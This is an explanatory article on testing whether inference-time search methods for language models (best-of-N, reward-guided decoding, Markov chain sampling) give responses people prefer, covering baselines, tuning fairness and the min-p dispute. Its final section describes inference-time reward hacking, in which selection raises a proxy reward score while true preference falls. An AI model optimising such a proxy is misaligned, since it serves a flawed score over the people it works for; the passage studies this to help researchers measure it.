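# Testing whether inference-time search produces responses people prefer to greedy, sampled and reranked ones

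## What does it mean to search for a response at inference time?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is running the trained model on a prompt. The form of inference that uses the least compute makes one pass through the model per token and returns the first response it produces.

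Inference-time search uses more computation on a prompt than generating a single response does. A search procedure generates several candidate responses, or several beginnings of one, scores them, and uses the scores to choose, prune or rewrite them before the user sees anything. The model's weights don't change. Researchers usually call this "inference-time alignment" or "test-time alignment". Its appeal is that it could give people responses they like better without retraining the model.

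### How probabilities become a response

At each step the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives probabilities that sum to one. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

A request such as "Write a short note asking my neighbour to keep her dog quiet at night" has no single right answer. If the only possible opening tokens are "Hi", "Dear" and "Hello", with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

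Greedy decoding picks "Hi" because it has the highest probability, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating these steps until it reaches a stopping point. The same prompt therefore always gives the same note. This may not be the most probable note overall, because a likely first word can lead to unlikely continuations. Even the most probable note may not be a good one. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) explain why in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, using a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable run of 100 flips is 100 heads, although the coin normally produces a mix of heads and tails. Greedy decoding can also get stuck repeating the same text.

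Sampling draws each next token at random in proportion to its probability, so about 24 notes in 100 would open with "Dear". Over a long response, plain sampling will eventually pick a token that makes no sense, because a real vocabulary holds a great many such tokens at any given point, each with a tiny probability. One common adjustment, temperature, divides the logits by a constant before they are converted to probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, "Hi" rises to 0.87, and at 2 it falls to 0.51. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced another common adjustment, top-p or nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together pass a threshold p and discards the rest. With p at 0.9, "Hello" is discarded, and "Hi" and "Dear" rescale to 0.73 and 0.27.

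None of this involves any measure of whether the neighbour would take the note well. For that, search needs a second number.

### How human comparisons become a score

The second number usually comes from a reward model. Human raters read two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer, and developers train a separate model on many such choices to give any response a single score. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, describes the usual reward model as the same kind of network as a language model, with a final component that outputs one number. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, trained theirs on HH-RLHF, a public dataset with 112,000 training examples. Each example contains a prompt and two responses, one of which crowd workers judged more helpful and harmless.

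The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. If note A is friendly, mentions the hours when the barking happens and scores 2.0, while note B is curt and scores 0.8, the difference is 1.2. The formula then gives 0.77, which means that 77 raters in 100 are predicted to choose A. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.26 if the rater chose A and 1.46 if the rater chose B. In the second case, training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

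The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves the prediction unchanged, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. Raters compared only responses to the same prompt, so the scores of notes about dogs and the scores of pancake recipes aren't tied to a common scale. The scores also predict human choices only roughly. The reward model that Khanov and colleagues trained reached 74.58% accuracy on validation data, which means it put about one pair in four in the wrong order.

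### Ways to spend the extra computation

The simplest way to use a reward model at inference time is best-of-N, which samples N complete responses independently, scores each with the reward model, and returns the highest scorer. As Welleck and colleagues point out, it needs no access to the language model's internals, so it works with a model behind a commercial interface. Because best-of-N uses scores only after all N responses are finished, it is a form of reranking and the obvious baseline for methods that use scores during generation.

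Token-level guidance goes to the other extreme and consults the reward model at every token. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give the general rule:

score of a token = log-probability of the token + w × reward of the response so far with that token added

The weight w sets how much the reward counts. When w is 0, the rule is the same as greedy decoding. In the example, the log-probabilities of "Hi", "Dear" and "Hello" are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Suppose the reward model scores the three openings 0.2, 1.0 and 0.9. When w is 1, the totals are −0.21, −0.41 and −1.51, so "Hi" is still chosen. When w is 1.5, they are −0.11, 0.09 and −1.06, so "Dear" is chosen instead.

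ARGS, the method of Khanov and colleagues, applies this rule to the k most probable tokens, so each generated token requires one call to the language model and k calls to the reward model. They set k to 10 in their main tests; *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses the same method with k set to 25. ARGS returns one response and never completes any others.

Reward models are usually trained on finished responses, so it is awkward to use one to score an unfinished response, such as a note that so far contains only the word "Dear". *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) instead uses a prefix scorer, a model that rates unfinished text. Chittepu and colleagues describe one version of this scorer as an estimate of the reward still to come.

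Scoring in blocks is a compromise between scoring every word and scoring only the whole response. In the blockwise form of *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, the language model samples K continuations of M tokens each, the prefix scorer rates all K, and the best block is added to the response before the next round starts. If M is as long as the response, there is only one round, and *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the procedure is then equivalent to best-of-K. Reranking and search therefore differ partly in how often the scorer is used.

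Token-level and block-level guidance can't undo a choice once it is made. Beam search reduces the risk of a bad choice by keeping several partial notes. It extends each of them, scores all the extensions, keeps the top few, and finally returns the best complete note. The classical version scores by the language model's own probability, and the reward-guided version uses a reward or a prefix score instead. Tree search can also return to a branch that it had left. In Monte Carlo tree search, each cycle picks a promising partial response, extends it, scores the outcome, and credits that score to every branch along the path, so that later cycles visit the better branches more often. The examples in Wu's survey come mostly from mathematics, planning and code, where a branch is a step of reasoning, but in a note to a neighbour a branch might be a sentence.

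Critique and revision works on whole drafts. The language model writes a note, a critic comments on it ("this sounds like a threat, and it never mentions a time"), and the model rewrites it using the prompt, the draft and the comments. In Self-Refine, one model does both jobs. Reflexion adds a store of earlier feedback. Other systems train a separate critic, partly because, as Wu reports, several studies argue that general-purpose models have trouble finding their own mistakes unaided. Each round takes two calls, one for the critique and one for the rewrite, and the user gets the last draft. The critique may not include a score, so unless someone adds a scoring step, the process doesn't check whether the third draft is better than the first.

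Markov chain methods have a different goal. They do not look for the highest score. They try to draw a response at random from a reward-tilted distribution, in which

probability of a response ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

The reference probability is the one that the unchanged language model assigns. If only three notes were possible, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, their tilted probabilities at β = 1 would be 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. A very large β leaves the reference probabilities almost unchanged, and a β near zero puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring note. In between, the tilted distribution balances a high average reward against staying close to the reference model. It maximizes the average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model, where KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution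 has moved from another.

Real notes are too many to list, and exact tilted probabilities would require a sum over all of them. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, get round this with a procedure called QAlign:

1. Start from an ordinary sampled note.
2. Pick a random cut point, keep the text before it, and let the language model write a new ending.
3. Score the new version with the reward model, and accept it with probability min(1, exp((new reward − old reward) / β) × old length / new length). Otherwise keep the old note.
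4. Go back to step 2, for as many steps as the budget allows.

The sum that can't be computed cancels because step 3 uses only a ratio between two notes. If the current note has 60 tokens and a reward of 1.2, and the rewrite has 50 tokens and a reward of 0.9, the chain accepts the rewrite with probability 0.89 at β = 1 and 0.06 at β = 0.1. So the chain sometimes moves to a note with a lower reward. If it never did, it would be climbing towards the maximum instead of sampling.

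QAlign's chain produces a collection of notes. For open-ended prompts, Faria and Smith return the one with the highest average word overlap with the others, a rule called minimum Bayes risk, so the returned note need not have the highest reward. They reject the word "search" in their title, but QAlign is still a search method in the broad sense because a reward score steers the rewriting. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, target the same tilted distribution with a different method. They start from one response and repeatedly adjust the logits at all its positions at once, in the direction that raises log-probability plus weighted reward, with some random noise added. This requires access to the internals of both models.

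The amount of work varies a great deal. For a note of 128 tokens, with settings chosen only for illustration, simple arithmetic gives:

| Method | Settings | Tokens generated | Scorer calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding or one sample | none | 128 | 0 |
| Best-of-N | N = 16 | 2,048 | 16 |
| Token-level guidance | k = 10 | 128 | 1,280 |
| Block-level guidance | K = 4, blocks of 16 tokens | 512 | 32 |
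| Beam search | 4 partial notes kept, 4 extensions of 16 tokens each | 2,048 | 128 |
| Critique and revision | 3 rounds | 512, plus the critiques | 3 critiques |
| Markov chain sampling | 32 steps | about 2,200 | 33 |

Token-level guidance takes much more compute than greedy decoding if the reward model is large, even though both generate about the same number of tokens. Khanov and colleagues, for example, built their reward model from the same 7-billion-parameter model that it then steered.

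### Generator, scorer and evaluator

All of these methods use a generator and a scorer. The generator is the reference model, which writes the text. The scorer is a reward model, prefix scorer or critic that rates the text while the method is running. Testing a method also requires an evaluator to compare the finished responses. The evaluator may be a group of human raters or a judge model, a language model used in their place.

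The scorer used in the search should be kept separate from the evaluator, because in theory the scorer only approximates what people want. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, distinguish the true reward, such as how helpful a person would find the response, from an imperfect reward model. The designer of the method does not know the true reward, so the method can use only the reward model. Welleck and colleagues describe two levels of approximation, in which a reward function is a proxy for the user's notion of what is acceptable and the learned scorer is a proxy for that reward function.

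Published evaluations often include the average reward of the returned responses, computed with the same scorer that guided the search. Khanov and colleagues do this openly, as do Yuan and colleagues. This average is a reasonable check that the search finds text the scorer rates highly, but it cannot show that people prefer that text. To assess preference, Khanov and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate pairs of responses to 300 prompts, and Chittepu and colleagues used separately published reward and cost models along with a GPT judge. A separate evaluator is an improvement, though it may still share the scorer's errors, for instance if both learned from similar comparisons.

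The test fixes a set of prompts, a reference model, and the compute each method may use per prompt. For each prompt, the search method and a baseline each return one response, and an evaluator that played no part in generating either one chooses between them. The claim is that the searched response wins more than half the time, counting a tie as half a win, and that the evaluator's choices match those of the people whose preferences are at issue.

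Each fixed item rules out a rival explanation. If the two methods use different reference models, better training could account for the difference, and if they answer different prompts, one may have had easier prompts. Without a stated budget, a method can win just by using more computation. Huang and colleagues count the budget in queries, where one query draws a complete response and reads its probability and reward. That unit suits best-of-N but is a poor fit for token-level guidance, which scores hundreds of fragments to finish one response, so other comparisons need to count tokens, arithmetic operations, time or money. What a win means also depends on the baseline. Greedy decoding can't use a larger budget, so a win over it shows only that the extra computation helped. A win over best-of-N on the same budget would show that steering the text as it forms helps more than picking from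 finished drafts.

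## Which baselines must a search method beat?

A search method can win a comparison for reasons that have little to do with its search. The baseline may have used a poor temperature, the reward model may be good enough to pick a good response from any set of drafts, or a second draft may help regardless of what guided it. Each explanation implies that some simpler method would have done as well, and running that method on the same prompts tests it.

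Nine simpler methods cover most of the rival explanations:

| Baseline | What it returns | Explanation that a win over it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | The response built from the most probable token at each step | The model's default response was already as good |
| One sample | One random response | Greedy text is dull or repetitive, and any random sample would have beaten it |
| Sampling with tuned temperature and top-p | One random response at the best settings | Better settings would have given the same gain for free |
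| Random choice among N samples | One of N responses, picked blindly | Something in the pipeline other than the scores made the difference |
| Best-of-N with the same reward model | The highest scorer of N responses | The reward model accounts for the gain without any steering |
| Block-level best-of-N | A response built from the highest-scoring blocks | Scoring unfinished text accounts for the gain, whatever else the search does |
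| Minimum Bayes risk reranking | The candidate most similar to the others | Agreement among samples would have found an equally good response |
| Revision without reward feedback | A rewritten draft | A second draft would have helped anyway |
| A model trained on the same reward signal | One response from the retrained model | Training would have made equally good use of the preference data |

A search method doesn't have to beat all nine baselines to support a claim. Beating the first four is enough to show that extra computation improves a model's responses, but a new search algorithm must also beat best-of-N, and usually block-level best-of-N, to count as an advance. Researchers go wrong when they claim an advance with evidence only that extra computation helps.

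### Greedy decoding, sampling and a placebo

A search method can easily beat greedy decoding even if the search itself doesn't help. Greedy text can be repetitive, so a single random sample might beat it too, and a method that samples its candidates could win for the same reason. Comparing the method with a single random sample shows whether search improves on sampling alone. Because one sample can be unusually good or bad on any given prompt, averaging the results over several samples per prompt makes the comparison more reliable.

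Sampling also has settings, such as temperature, that can be changed without using more compute per response. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo compare creative writing by openchat-3.5 with text that the same model produced by plain sampling at a temperature of 1. Plain sampling at a temperature of 1.5 won 53.18% of the comparisons, with a standard error of 1 to 1.5 points. A search method that won 53% against temperature-1 sampling on those prompts would therefore have done no better than raising the temperature to 1.5.

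Random choice among N samples is a useful baseline because it runs the whole pipeline without using the scores. The chosen response has exactly the same distribution as a single sample, so it should win half the time against one. If it wins 55% over a large number of prompts, something other than the scores is helping, such as a filter that discards drafts that hit the token limit. The results of Nguyen and colleagues include a check of this sort, in which plain sampling at a temperature of 1 scored 49.97% against other samples drawn the same way.

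Another baseline is a random pick from the search method's own final candidates. If a beam search ends with four notes to the neighbour, and evaluators like a random one as much as the highest-scoring one, then the final selection step adds nothing, and any gain over ordinary sampling came from the steering during generation.

### Why best-of-N is hard to beat

Best-of-N with the same reward model is the most important baseline on the list, and it is stronger than it looks. It uses the same generator and scorer as the search method and differs only in that it doesn't steer generation.

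Take 17 samples from the reference model for one prompt, and assume that no two have the same reward. Give 16 of them to best-of-16 and keep the last one as the single-sample baseline. Each of the 17 is equally likely to have the highest reward, so best-of-16 wins unless the sample kept back happens to be the top one. That gives it 16 chances in 17, or 94.1%. In general:

P(best-of-n beats one sample) = n / (n + 1)

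With four samples, the win rate is already 80%. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to explain the formula before proving it as an upper bound. The result doesn't depend on the quality of the reward model. A scorer that gave every response a random number would also produce a win rate of 94.1% if the same numbers decided the winner.

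The argument extends to two rerankers with different numbers of samples. Pool the n samples of one with the m samples of the other. The top response is equally likely to be any of the n + m, so:

P(best-of-n beats best-of-m) = n / (n + m)

Best-of-32 therefore beats best-of-16 two times in three, with no better algorithm. Now suppose that a search method spends twice as much as its best-of-16 baseline and wins 65% of the comparisons by reward score. It has done slightly worse than drawing 16 more samples would have done. (What counts as "twice as much" is a problem of its own when methods spend their compute in different ways.)

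A weak baseline also hides differences between strong methods. Against a single sample, best-of-16 wins 94.1% of the time and best-of-32 wins 97.0%. The gap is three points, yet best-of-32 beats best-of-16 two-thirds of the time. Two methods that both win around 95% of the time against a single sample need to be compared directly.

All of these figures assume that the reward model is also the evaluator. Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) used a separate evaluator in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*. They ran best-of-30 on eight language models with prompts from HH-RLHF, using a small reward model with 304 million parameters. Judged by that reward model, best-of-30 could beat a single response up to 96.8% of the time. Judged by GPT-4.1, it won between 62% and 77% of the time, depending on the language model. Ties may explain a little of the shortfall, but most of it presumably comes from GPT-4.1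 and the reward model ranking responses differently. Selecting more strongly for the reward score can even make responses worse, so a larger N isn't automatically a stronger baseline when the evaluator is different. A fair test therefore reports best-of-N at several values of N.

### How far selection moves the model

Picking high-scoring responses changes which responses users get, and researchers measure the change as the KL divergence from the reference model. They prefer this divergence to be small because they think a model that has changed little has probably kept its other abilities.

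For best-of-n the divergence also follows from order statistics, the mathematics of ranked samples. Replace each response's reward with its percentile among the reference model's responses, written as a number u between 0 and 1. One random response is equally likely to land anywhere in that range, so its density is 1 throughout. The highest of n responses lands below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities, taken over the responses that best-of-n returns:

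KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step uses the fact that log u averages −1/n for the highest of n draws. With 16 samples, the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94, or 1.84 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). The divergence grows slowly. Going from 16 samples to 32 adds only 0.66 nats.

Many published papers treat this formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound, as is n/(n + 1) for the win rate. They illustrate the first point with a model that has two equally likely responses, with rewards 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns the worse response only when all n samples are the worse one, which has probability 1/2ⁿ, so with a large n it nearly always returns the better one. But a single sample is also the better response half the time, and then the two methods tie. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate cannot exceed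 0.75. The KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, because selection can at most double the probability of a response that had a probability of one half.

| n | Win rate against one sample: bound | Win rate with two responses | KL: bound | KL with two responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 71.9% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 75.0% | 1.84 | 0.69 |
| 32 | 97.0% | 75.0% | 2.50 | 0.69 |

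The formulas are close to exact when responses almost never repeat. If no response has a probability above δ, the true win rate falls short of n/(n + 1) by at most (n − 1)δ/2. With 16 samples and a δ of 0.001, that is less than one percentage point. For a hundred-word note, δ is far smaller still because the note can be written in so many ways. But Beirami and colleagues found the KL formula loose even at n of about 20 for a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?" A prompt set full of short factual questions therefore limits the win rate any method can reach, because many comparisons will be between identical responses.

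Beirami and colleagues also compared best-of-n with the highest win rate that any method could get at the same KL divergence from the reference model. In their examples, the two curves nearly coincide. So, as scored by the reward model, a search method can't win much more often than best-of-n without moving further from the reference model. It might still match best-of-n with less compute, or win more often by moving further.

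A simple method called "rewind-and-repeat" illustrates the second option. It keeps sampling until a response passes a set reward threshold, then returns that response. If one response in 16 passes, it needs 16 samples on average, the same number as best-of-16. Against a single sample, rewind-and-repeat wins 96.9% of the time with a KL divergence of 2.77, while best-of-16 wins 94.1% of the time with a KL divergence of 1.84. By the same arithmetic, rewind-and-repeat beats best-of-16 about 63% of the time. So a flexible stopping point alone can produce a respectable-looking win over best-of-N at equal average compute. Matching these numbers exactly would require a threshold suited to each prompt, which nobody knows in advance. But any search method that stops early on some prompts and continues on others should be compared with a baseline that can do the same.

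### Scoring in blocks

Citing earlier experiments, Beirami and colleagues report that block-level best-of-N generally reaches a similar balance of reward and KL divergence to ordinary best-of-N with a tenth of the samples. A more elaborate search method that also scores unfinished text will get this benefit too, so comparing it only with ordinary best-of-N can't show whether the added complexity helps.

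Quamar and colleagues compared ways of distributing the same number of candidates across a response. Their method, AdaSearch, draws more candidates for some blocks than for others. In their illustration, AdaSearch draws 6, 3, 2 and 1 candidates for the four blocks of a response, while block-level best-of-N draws 3 for each. Both draw 12 in total, so they differ only in where the candidates go. The researchers also tested the reverse, with most of the candidates at the end. Across four datasets, drawing more candidates early did best, an even spread came second, and drawing more late did worst. That ordering is better evidence for their idea, that the opening of a response matters most, than a win over best-of-30 would have been.

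A comparison between a search method and best-of-N has to use the same scorer for both. Some search methods use a prefix scorer, while the best-of-N baseline uses an ordinary reward model, so search could win because its scorer is better. Running best-of-N a second time, with the prefix scorer rating the finished responses, would separate the effect of the search from the effect of the scorer.

### Reranking and revising without a reward model

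Minimum Bayes risk reranking needs no reward model. It takes the rule that QAlign uses for its final choice and applies it to N ordinary samples:

chosen response = the candidate y with the highest average of u(y, y′) over all candidates y′

Here u is any measure of similarity, such as the word overlap that Faria and Smith use. Suppose the model has written four notes to the neighbour. Notes A, B and C ask politely for quiet after ten o'clock, and note D threatens to call the police.

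| | A | B | C | D | Average similarity to the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.6 | – | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | – | 0.1 | 0.43 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | – | 0.13 |

The rule returns B. With 16 candidates, it compares 120 pairs, which takes little compute when the comparison only counts words. On tasks with a definite answer, u can be 1 when two final answers match and 0 otherwise, which makes the rule equivalent to majority voting.

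Minimum Bayes risk selection protects against odd samples, so it would drop an unusually charming note as well as a threatening one. A reward model may do much the same, giving low scores to strange drafts and similar scores to all the normal ones. If so, evaluators will like the minimum Bayes risk choice about as much as the searched response, and the reward model was unnecessary. If they clearly prefer the searched response, that suggests the scores carry information about what people like, beyond what is typical of the model.

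This baseline matters more than usual for QAlign because both use the same final rule, so comparing them isolates what the chain adds. On tasks with definite answers, Faria and Smith include the matching control, majority voting over independent samples. They also include a version that weights each sample's vote in proportion to exp(reward / β). Weighted voting uses the reward model but can't steer generation, so it works poorly when the reference model rarely writes a high-reward response.

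A search method should also beat revision without reward feedback. In this baseline, the language model rewrites its draft for as many rounds as the search method uses, with no score to guide it or to choose among the drafts. If people like the result as much as the searched response, the gain came from repeated rewriting. The baseline is worth running on preference tasks even though models have trouble finding their own mistakes. The failures that Faria and Smith cite are in reasoning, where answers are right or wrong, and noticing that a note sounds rude is arguably easier than noticing a wrong step in a proof.

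### Training on the same reward signal

Researchers can also use the comparisons that they used for the reward model to train the language model itself. One common way is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model's weights to make preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones. A DPO-trained model returns its first response, so it needs no more compute than ordinary generation. If people like that response as much as the one found by search, search uses extra compute per response without getting a better result from the same data.

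Faria and Smith ran this comparison with 8-billion-parameter models from TÜLU 3, an open model family. They applied QAlign to the version without preference training and compared it with the DPO-trained version. To even out the inference compute, they took a majority vote over many samples from the DPO model. QAlign had the lower average error rate. Their plot leaves out the compute used for DPO training, about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the comparison if anything favoured DPO. But the tests covered mathematics, factual knowledge and instruction following, where automatic checks decide what is right, so the results provide little evidence of which responses people would prefer.

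Training the model may not give a stronger baseline than best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which best-of-n gave a better balance of win rate and KL divergence than reinforcement learning. People who use a model only through a commercial interface often can't retrain it, so a comparison with training matters less to them in practice.

Preference training and search also provide some of the same gains. Quamar and colleagues compared best-of-30 with a plain response from the same model, using TÜLU 3 models from before and after DPO. On HH-RLHF prompts, best-of-30 won 69% of comparisons before DPO and 62% after, and its win rate also fell on the other three datasets. A method tested only on models without preference training may therefore look better than it would on the models most people use.

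### Equal tuning effort

Search methods have many settings. Token-level guidance needs a reward weight and a number of candidate tokens, beam search needs a width and a block length, and QAlign needs a β and a number of steps. If someone tries 20 combinations, reports the best, and compares it with a baseline at its default settings, the comparison favors the search method because it had 20 chances to score well and the baseline had one.

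The earlier formula shows how much unequal tuning can distort a result. Suppose the two methods are equally good, their settings make no real difference, and the measured scores vary only by independent chance. With 20 settings for the search method and two for the baseline, the search method gets the top score with probability 20/22, or 91%. In practice some settings are better than others, which adds to the distortion because the less-tuned baseline then misses a real improvement as well as a lucky one.

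A fair comparison gives each method the same number of settings to try or the same compute for tuning, chooses the settings on one set of prompts, and compares the methods on another. Best-of-N needs its own tuning because the temperature that suits a single sample may be too low for best-of-16. At a temperature near zero, the 16 samples are nearly identical, so the reward model has almost nothing to choose between.

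### The min-p dispute

A dispute over a sampling rule shows how much these choices can matter. Min-p, which Nguyen and colleagues proposed as an alternative to top-p, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. In the earlier example, where "Hi" has a probability of 0.67, a fraction of 0.2 sets the cut-off at 0.13. This keeps "Dear" at 0.24 and drops "Hello" at 0.09. The cut-off is high when one token is very likely and low when the probability is spread over many. Nguyen and colleagues argued that this keeps text coherent at high temperatures, and that min-p beat top-p on benchmarks, in comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo, and in human ratings. ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, selected the paper for an oral presentation in 2025.

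Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, found that the released results for the judge comparison covered about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for plain sampling. If settings made no difference, the extra ones alone would give min-p a higher best score than top-p two times in three, and a higher one than plain sampling about ten times in eleven. The min-p paper reported win rates of 52.01% for min-p and 50.07% for top-p. Schaeffer and colleagues found that each method also had a second score, 50.14% for min-p and 50.43% for top-p, and that the paper had used min-p's higher score and top-p's lower one. Top-p leads on the two unused scores. The revised paper gives 50.43% for top-p.

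The human ratings used a weak baseline setting in half of the conditions. Participants scored sets of three stories from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity, and in those conditions top-p ran with p at 0.1. At that value the model must pick its most probable token whenever that token has a probability of at least 10%, so the method is close to greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, raters gave the top-p stories from this setting 2.40 for diversity, against 5.83 for min-p. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the original analysis pooled these conditions with the others, which lowered top-p's average.

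The study had also collected ratings for plain sampling, a third of all the scores, and the first versions of the paper left them out. The revised paper includes them. At a temperature of 1, the quality ratings were:

| Condition | Plain sampling | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower diversity (top-p at 0.1, min-p at 0.2) | 7.55 | 5.96 | 7.06 |
| Higher diversity (top-p at 0.9, min-p at 0.05) | 7.96 | 7.67 | 8.02 |

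Plain sampling beat min-p in the condition where min-p beat top-p by more than a point, and trailed min-p by 0.06 in the other. Plain sampling has no p to set, so its two scores should be for the same method, but they differ by 0.41. The choice of stories or ordinary variation among raters can apparently change a score by much more than 0.06. Schaeffer and colleagues tested the higher-diversity conditions one by one. After they corrected for running 12 tests, min-p was significantly ahead in only one, which compared its quality with that of plain sampling at a temperature of 3.

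The critics then compared the methods with equal tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using nine models, each before and after instruction training. They tried 31 temperatures, and six values of the extra setting for each of top-k (which keeps the k most probable tokens), top-p and min-p. To equalise tuning effort, they drew the same number of settings at random for each method, took the best score, repeated this 150 times and averaged the results. Schaeffer (2025), in a blog post also titled *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, summarises the results as showing that the sampling method made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better for the other three. The min-p authors objected that most of the models had received the wrong prompt format. The critics had taken that format from the min-p authors' public notebook, but reran the tests with the standard one.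 Min-p then did best for two models, both from the Gemma 2 family.

Nguyen and colleagues make the fullest case for the other side in the May 2025 revision of the min-p paper, which appeared a month before the critique but after the two groups had met. They defend comparing methods at the same temperature because users commonly pick a temperature and keep it. They say they took the top-p values of 0.9 and 0.95 from common recommendations and published assessments. They withdrew a claim that 54,000 code repositories used min-p, which came from a search with many false positives. They also ran a second human study, which in their view reinforced the first. Schaeffer and colleagues read the same data as showing a min-p lead only in conditions where every method scored worse than it could have.

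Much of the disagreement is due to the choice of temperature. On GSM8K with a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral, Nguyen and colleagues report accuracies of 18.42% for min-p and 0.68% for top-p at a temperature of 1.5, and 35.18% and 36.09% at 0.7. Min-p is far better at 1.5, but slightly worse if each method uses the better of its two temperatures. A test of which response people prefer should let each method use its best temperature, because readers never see the temperature. If someone wants a high temperature to get varied drafts, the test has to measure variety. Nguyen and colleagues did this in one comparison that gave both methods equal tuning effort, plotting accuracy against diversity for 20 settings of each. Min-p did better than top-p, but that result covers only one model on mathematics problems.

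The critique is also limited because its large sweep used problems with correct answers, so it doesn't directly test preference. Schaeffer and colleagues say that new evidence could change their conclusions, and that more research is needed on whether all samplers perform about equally after equal tuning. But they make a good case that the original evidence didn't show an advantage for min-p at ordinary temperatures.

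Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, argues that the pattern recurred a year later with p-less sampling, another ICLR oral presentation. The main results compared p-less with baselines at single default settings. The p-less team also reported a wider sweep for one of its three models, in which top-p scored 0.264 on GSM8K and p-less scored 0.267. This is one side's account, and reviewers have rejected the critics' paper several times, some of them objecting to its focus on particular papers. Schaeffer also notes that the human evaluation compared p-less stories written at a temperature of 2 with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1, so raters were judging two changes at once. A comparison between a search method and best-of-N has the same flaw if the two draw their candidates at different temperatures.

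## Does a higher reward score mean a more preferred response?

A search method selects for the reward score, so a higher score confirms only that the selection works. Reward scores do carry information about what people like, but selection inflates them. Each score is partly quality, meaning how much people would like the response, and partly error. The top scorer among 16 notes to the neighbour probably scored highest both because it is good and because the reward model overrated it. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and pays too much.

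Suppose quality and error vary independently from note to note, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 16 scores is then, on average, 2.50 above the mean score. Half of that is quality and half is error, so an evaluation with the same reward model would show a gain of 2.50 when the real gain is 1.25.

More samples still help in this example because quality keeps rising at half the rate of the score. Quality can fall only if the reward model is less reliable among its highest-scoring responses than among ordinary ones.

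### Four evaluators and the errors they leave in

Evaluating responses with the same reward model that guided the search doesn't correct any of that model's errors, and the search favors responses that the model scores far too high.

Scoring with a different reward model trained on similar data removes some of the overestimate. The two models won't share errors caused by chance events in training, but they will share those that come from the data. If the raters behind both datasets tended to pick longer notes, both models have probably learned to reward length. In the example above, if the second model's errors were the same size as the first's but uncorrelated with them, scoring with it would give the true average gain of 1.25. The measured gain would rise to 1.87 with a correlation of 0.5, and to the full 2.50 with a correlation of 1. Nobody can measure this correlation without knowing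 the true quality, so the result is more convincing when the two models come from different data and different developers.

A "gold" reward model serves as the ground truth in a controlled experiment. Researchers pick one reward model, usually a large one, and use its scores to decide which response in each pair is better. They train smaller proxy models on those labels, search with a proxy, and evaluate the results with the gold model. The gold model can score millions of responses cheaply, but its scores can still differ from people's preferences. If it overrates long notes, the proxies learn to do so too, and a method that pads its notes gets a higher score. These experiments are good for studying how a proxy fails, but they can't establish that people prefer what a method returns.

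Human raters make the choices that the evaluation is trying to measure, so the only errors left are their own. They disagree, lose concentration, and may fail to notice that a confident answer is wrong. With few raters or prompts, chance can move the result by several points. Some human errors can also favour the search. If the training data came from hurried raters who liked a confident tone, the reward model learned to reward that tone, and hurried raters in the evaluation will like it again. This matters when the evaluation is meant to measure what people would choose after reading carefully.

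### When the score rises and preference falls

Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking, the inference-time form of reward over-optimisation, for any method with a setting that raises both the average reward score and the KL divergence from the reference model. For best-of-N, that setting is N. Hacking occurs if raising the setting beyond some value makes the average true reward lower than it was at that value, even though the score and the divergence keep rising. They call this value the hacking threshold.

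A method that has gone past the threshold can still be better than a single sample. For example, best-of-256 can be worse than best-of-16 but still much better than a single sample. Comparing best-of-256 only with a single sample could therefore miss the over-optimisation.

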